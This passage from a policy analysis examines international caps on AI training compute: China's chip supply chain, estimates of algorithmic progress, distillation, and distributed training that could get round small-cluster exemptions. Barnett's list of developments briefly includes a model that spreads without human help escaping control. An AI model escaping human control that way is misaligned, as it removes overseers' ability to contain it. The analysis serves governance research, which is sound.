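| Make enough chips with Chinese memory in one year to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP | 2026, if it put most of them in one place |
| Make as much computing power in a year as Nvidia did in 2026 | After 2030 |
| Mass-produce logic with its own EUV machines | Early 2030s at best |
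| Match Nvidia's chips | Not before 2030, and perhaps never |

The first row follows from the 120,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM. About 80,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, ignoring the software trouble. This isn't complete independence, because SMIC would still make the chips' logic on foreign machines, but it already owns those machines, so no foreign government would have to approve a new sale.

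Forecasters who disagree about the supply chain are often considering different parts of it. Belfield, in the paper dated September 2024 that appeared online in July 2025, thinks the supply chain will probably stay concentrated for the foreseeable future because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Ansari argued in April 2026 that the time left to use this concentration is shrinking because China is investing heavily to escape it.

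Ansari and Belfield don't differ much about China's progress. Ansari quotes Belfield's summary that Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". He also cites one assessment that China is generations behind in EUV and another that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western ones. He gives no date for the window to close.

They disagree more about how to use the concentration of chip supply. Belfield wants to use it to control who can train at the frontier, with a threshold that rises over time. He says a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may be possible by 2030 and would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's entire 2030 output would supply only about one cluster of that size. A country four years behind in chips can stay shut out of frontier training for a long time.

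Ansari wants manufacturers to build counters and off-switches into every chip, which would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. The counters would arrive too late if a large share of the world's chips already came from factories that ignored the requirement. If chip-making ability takes "years" to spread, that is ample time for Belfield's purpose but not much for Ansari's.

Belfield and Ansari also treat the controls differently. Belfield grants that denying China chips encourages it to make its own, but says it already has that incentive. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lax ones let evasion continue.

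The 2026 evidence supports Belfield's view of the frontier until about 2030 and Ansari's view that little time is left for new hardware, though both judgments could change. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that the controls on machines and memory last. Because it extrapolates from published roadmaps, it would be too slow if AI greatly sped up chip engineering. Policy on finished chips could matter sooner. CFR calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

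### A Chinese supply chain under a cap

If China stayed outside a cap, having its own supply chain would remove the main tool for stopping it. China could also sell chips to other countries that refused to join. For now, Huawei can't meet demand at home, so it has few chips to spare.

If China signed a cap, Beijing would order its own firms to report what they made and inspectors would check the reports, so the limit would no longer depend on foreign companies refusing to sell. China's supply chain is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of the logic chips, and CXMT and XMC make the HBM. Inspectors could compare the memory going into a packaging plant with the chips coming out, as they would at TSMC.

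Having its own chip supply might even make China more willing to sign. A government that relies on its rival's allies for chips has to worry that they will cut it off over Taiwan or a trade dispute even if it keeps to the cap, so it would risk less by agreeing if it had its own factories.

It also risks less by cheating. Suppose China imports 3 million H100-equivalents a year under a cap, and the punishment for a violation is to stop those imports.

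| Year | China's own output (H100-equivalents) | Share of new supply lost in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 75% |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | 14 to 20% |

In the cheating inequality, the punishment, S, shrinks, but the chance of detection, q, need not if inspectors can get into Chinese factories. However, q then depends on China's continued consent, since no foreign supplier could make up for a refusal of entry by halting production. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up its large clusters, but a state with its own chip plants could start replacing them immediately.

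The other governments would therefore need penalties that don't involve chips, such as tariffs. They would also have a good reason to negotiate early, because a government that still needs TSMC, ASML and foreign memory is more likely to agree to rules about monitors in chip factories. Once Chinese factories can supply most of the chips China wants, only Beijing could order them to put counters in their chips.

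## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Within a few years, algorithmic progress may let a small cluster train models that need a vast one today. Many more people could then train a dangerous model, however few companies make the chips. A compute cap could therefore stop working even if governments tracked every AI chip in the world, including those from Chinese factories.

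### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same capability. If a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 with a new method, the gain is 10-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the estimates and divides them into two types.

The simpler type starts with a level of capability, such as a score on a set of tests. For each date, the researcher finds the model that reached this level with the least compute, then draws a line through the results. The slope is the rate of progress.

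The other type fits one formula to many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data behind it. They estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models and got about 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same while b rises by 0.297, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77 a year, which is about 6.

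The result depends heavily on k. The three Llama families gave rates from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. An alternative calculation gave 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

The figure of 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 paper that Ho also led. It covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only gains in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, and in 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

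The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, applied the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025, so the result includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. He drew a line for each of 12 levels of capability. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Much of the difference comes from one level, where compute seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average is about 25-fold.

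Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on two models whose training was unusually wasteful. Scher removed them and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but he agreed that 3-fold was too low.

In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, more than the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. Scher expected that an equally good model would need about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23, both well under the cap.

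Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher asks how quickly others can catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up can be faster than getting there first, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's answers. His method also selects the most efficient model at each date, so if Epoch AI has underestimated the compute of a selected model, the trend will look faster than it is.

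Experiments give lower estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2026) tested important innovations by removing them from models one at a time. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale the tested innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

They attribute most of the gap to methods that help more as training runs get larger. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although the experiments stopped at about 10^18. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and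 model size stay the same.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods alone, at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | |
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 57-fold | |
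| Ho's overall judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall judgement | Catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Ho doubts that new methods alone could produce progress of 10-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3, which came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data explains much of the gain. For a cap on training compute, it makes little difference whether savings come from methods or data, since either lets a smaller cluster reach the same capability. Planning for 10-fold a year seems reasonable, but the true rate could easily be a third of that or twice as much.

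### What this does to a cap

If the compute needed for a capability falls r-fold each year, it takes ln 100 / ln r years to fall 100-fold, for example from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speeds used earlier, that fall cuts the cluster needed for a one-year run from 8,000 H100s to 80, far too few for satellites to detect.

| Yearly fall | Years for a 100-fold fall | Years until a model like Grok 4 needs only 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can do what 256 do now |
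|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Counting from then, a developer could train an equally capable model within the draft treaty's cap by early 2031 at the slowest rate of decline, by spring 2028 at the middle rate and by early 2027 at the fastest.

The last column concerns the clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues use the 3-fold rate and point out that this limit would have to fall 3-fold a year to give the same protection, dropping below a single H100 after two and a half years. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor those.

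Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which would take nearly two years at the 3-fold annual rate. Governments would have time to adjust the limits to a steady trend, but a jump like this could come with little warning.

### Why the falling price of AI is a different measure

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by Epoch AI in September, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. This much-quoted figure is easy to mistake for the rate of algorithmic progress.

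Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the price drop at roughly 725-fold.

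These are the costs of running finished models, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains, and they can move differently from training compute. A developer can use extra compute to train a small model that will be cheap to run. Conversely, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of a larger Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

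Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when competition reduces profits. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Among openly available models, which it examined separately to allow for competition, the price fell about 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

We therefore can't use the 13-fold figure to estimate how quickly a secret training run could shrink. It matters more for what happens after someone has trained a dangerous model, because when a model takes less compute to run, more people can use it and the same chips can run more copies.

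### Cheaper chips and scattered clusters

Better hardware makes a given amount of compute cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. This is slow compared with algorithmic progress, but the two effects multiply. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 8,000 chips for a one-year run of 10^26 FLOP cost $250 million. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed 10-fold each year, the same capability would need only 80 H100-equivalents after two years, which would cost about $1.1 million at the lower hardware prices.

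Cheaper chips alone do not make a register that counts H100-equivalents ineffective, because a faster chip counts for more. But they let more compute fit into smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that some of this compute will end up in consumer graphics chips, which their analysis leaves out.

Developers may not need to put the chips in one building. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the model, so they need very fast connections. With low-communication methods, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred adjustments before the clusters average their changes, so they exchange data a hundredth as often. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

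The largest model Ansari reported from this kind of training had 10 billion parameters (weights). Barnett cites a March 2026 paper by Lidin and colleagues on pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half the draft treaty's cap.

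These methods could undermine the rule about small clusters. At the speeds used above, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Five such clusters, each too small to require monitoring, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency. Reaching 10^26 would take 500 clusters, which would be much harder to organise secretly. Algorithmic progress would reduce the number of clusters needed for a given capability.

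Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. A memory limit would restrict the size of model that each cluster could train. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and training needs several times more space than the weights alone. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a competent violator might disguise them.

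### Small copies of large models

Many developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. According to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. If that continued, a capability that first appeared in a few data centres would be available on home computers within a year.

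Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, helps small models catch up. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model it learned from with 3 percent of the training compute. That is about a 33-fold reduction, equal to more than three years of progress at the 3-fold yearly rate.

FLOP counts can understate the compute behind a distilled model, which is trained on a larger model's answers, because researchers usually count only the compute that trained the small model. The draft treaty sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, but a developer could instead use up to 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the answers of an old one that used 500 times as much. Without other rules, developers could transfer the abilities of today's largest models to small ones while staying under the cap.

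One reader replied to Scher's post that the outlook is less dire if small models depend on large ones to teach them, because a ban on new large models should then slow the small ones too. This is sensible for capabilities that nobody has reached yet. But the ban would not protect against capabilities that existing models already have, and each year without a cap adds to these.

### Does a cap have to fall every year?

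In a 2023 paper on compute efficiency and the spread of AI capabilities, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of algorithmic progress. The "access effect" lets more actors afford to reach a capability that already exists, and the "performance effect" lets developers reach new capabilities with the compute they already have.

Suppose a large developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a small one with 10^24, and methods improve 10-fold a year for both. After two years, the small developer can do what the large one did at the start. By then, the large one can train a model that would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the old methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments time to prepare before others catch up. With a 100-fold advantage in compute, that time is between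 about one and four years, as in the table above.

Whether a cap has to fall depends on which effect it is meant to counter. If governments want to keep a particular capability out of everyone's reach, they have to counter the access effect by lowering the cap as fast as others can catch up. If the compute needed for that capability falls 10-fold a year, a cap of 10^24 would have to become 10^22 after two years. Sixteen H100s could exceed the lower cap in a few weeks, so governments would also have to drop the exemption for small clusters.

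A fixed cap can still be useful if governments only want to slow down the leaders. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, algorithmic progress adds about 0.30 to a frontier model's capability score each year. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27. Holding compute constant would remove that 0.27 and cut the yearly gain roughly in half. A cap set well below the current frontier would do more at first, since no new model could match the best existing ones until algorithmic progress had made up the difference.

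The slowdown might be more than half. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that became more useful as developers used more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research that found the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, limiting compute would also slow the search for better methods. But the transformer's largest estimated gain is at 10^23 FLOP, so this offers little reassurance about what developers could already do with 10^24.

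A low fixed cap would also limit the leading companies to an amount of compute that thousands of other chip owners have. Once methods had improved enough for a capped run to produce a new capability, many developers could produce it at about the same time, and governments would lose the warning that Pilz, Heim and Brown hoped for. A government could avoid this by lowering the limit for everyone except a few closely watched projects, but its rivals would have to accept those projects.

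### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Barnett's August 2026 paper lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to, and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter violations |
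| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones; distributed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress continues; a new approach needs far less compute or gains its ability while running; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can spread without human help gets out |

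The items in the last row are mostly information, such as training methods, and governments cannot take information back once people have it. Barnett adds that a state could not even prove it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

The reversible items depend largely on political decisions. One is states' refusal to accept verification, which Barnett considers a major obstacle to restraint. Governments could agree to inspections at a single summit, but they would then have to write the agreement for the training methods that existed by then.

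The developments also make one another worse. If governments lose track of many chips, each improvement in distributed training becomes more dangerous because there are more hidden chips to connect.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return that governments could watch for. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Nobody can reliably measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself, either. Governments might realize only afterwards that they had passed that point, so he wants them to act early.

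His ranking is a judgement without probabilities, and it can't show how much time is left. The case for acting early is strongest for his less burdensome proposals, such as tracking chips, keeping chip-making machines from spreading and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These would be worth having even if the window stayed open for another decade. The case is weaker for the cap itself, which would be a burden from the first day, and uncertainty about the danger could equally make a government want to wait.

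### Restricting research

The draft treaty would address algorithmic progress by restricting the research that produces it. Members would ban work that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research on distributed training. Narrow applications like self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

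Even if the rules only slowed progress from 10-fold a year to 2-fold, a 100-fold fall in the compute needed would take 6.6 years instead of two. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future research to determine how much such bans could achieve.

Enforcement would focus on researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could interview them regularly and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done such research. Barnett thinks a secret state programme would struggle to hire leading researchers without anyone noticing.

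The research ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Governments would have to decide which ideas people may work on, and would get new powers to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse those powers, though they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The public would also lose more of the benefits of capable AI than under the cap alone, because the ban would block improvements that the cap still permits.

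Verification would also have gaps. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Its rivals might suspect a secret programme even if there was none.

The restrictions would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett points out that companies are racing to automate AI research, and interviews with human scientists would reveal little about work done by software. Governments would then have to inspect what people were doing with permitted models, including on small clusters, which is the kind of monitoring that a limit on training was supposed to make unnecessary.
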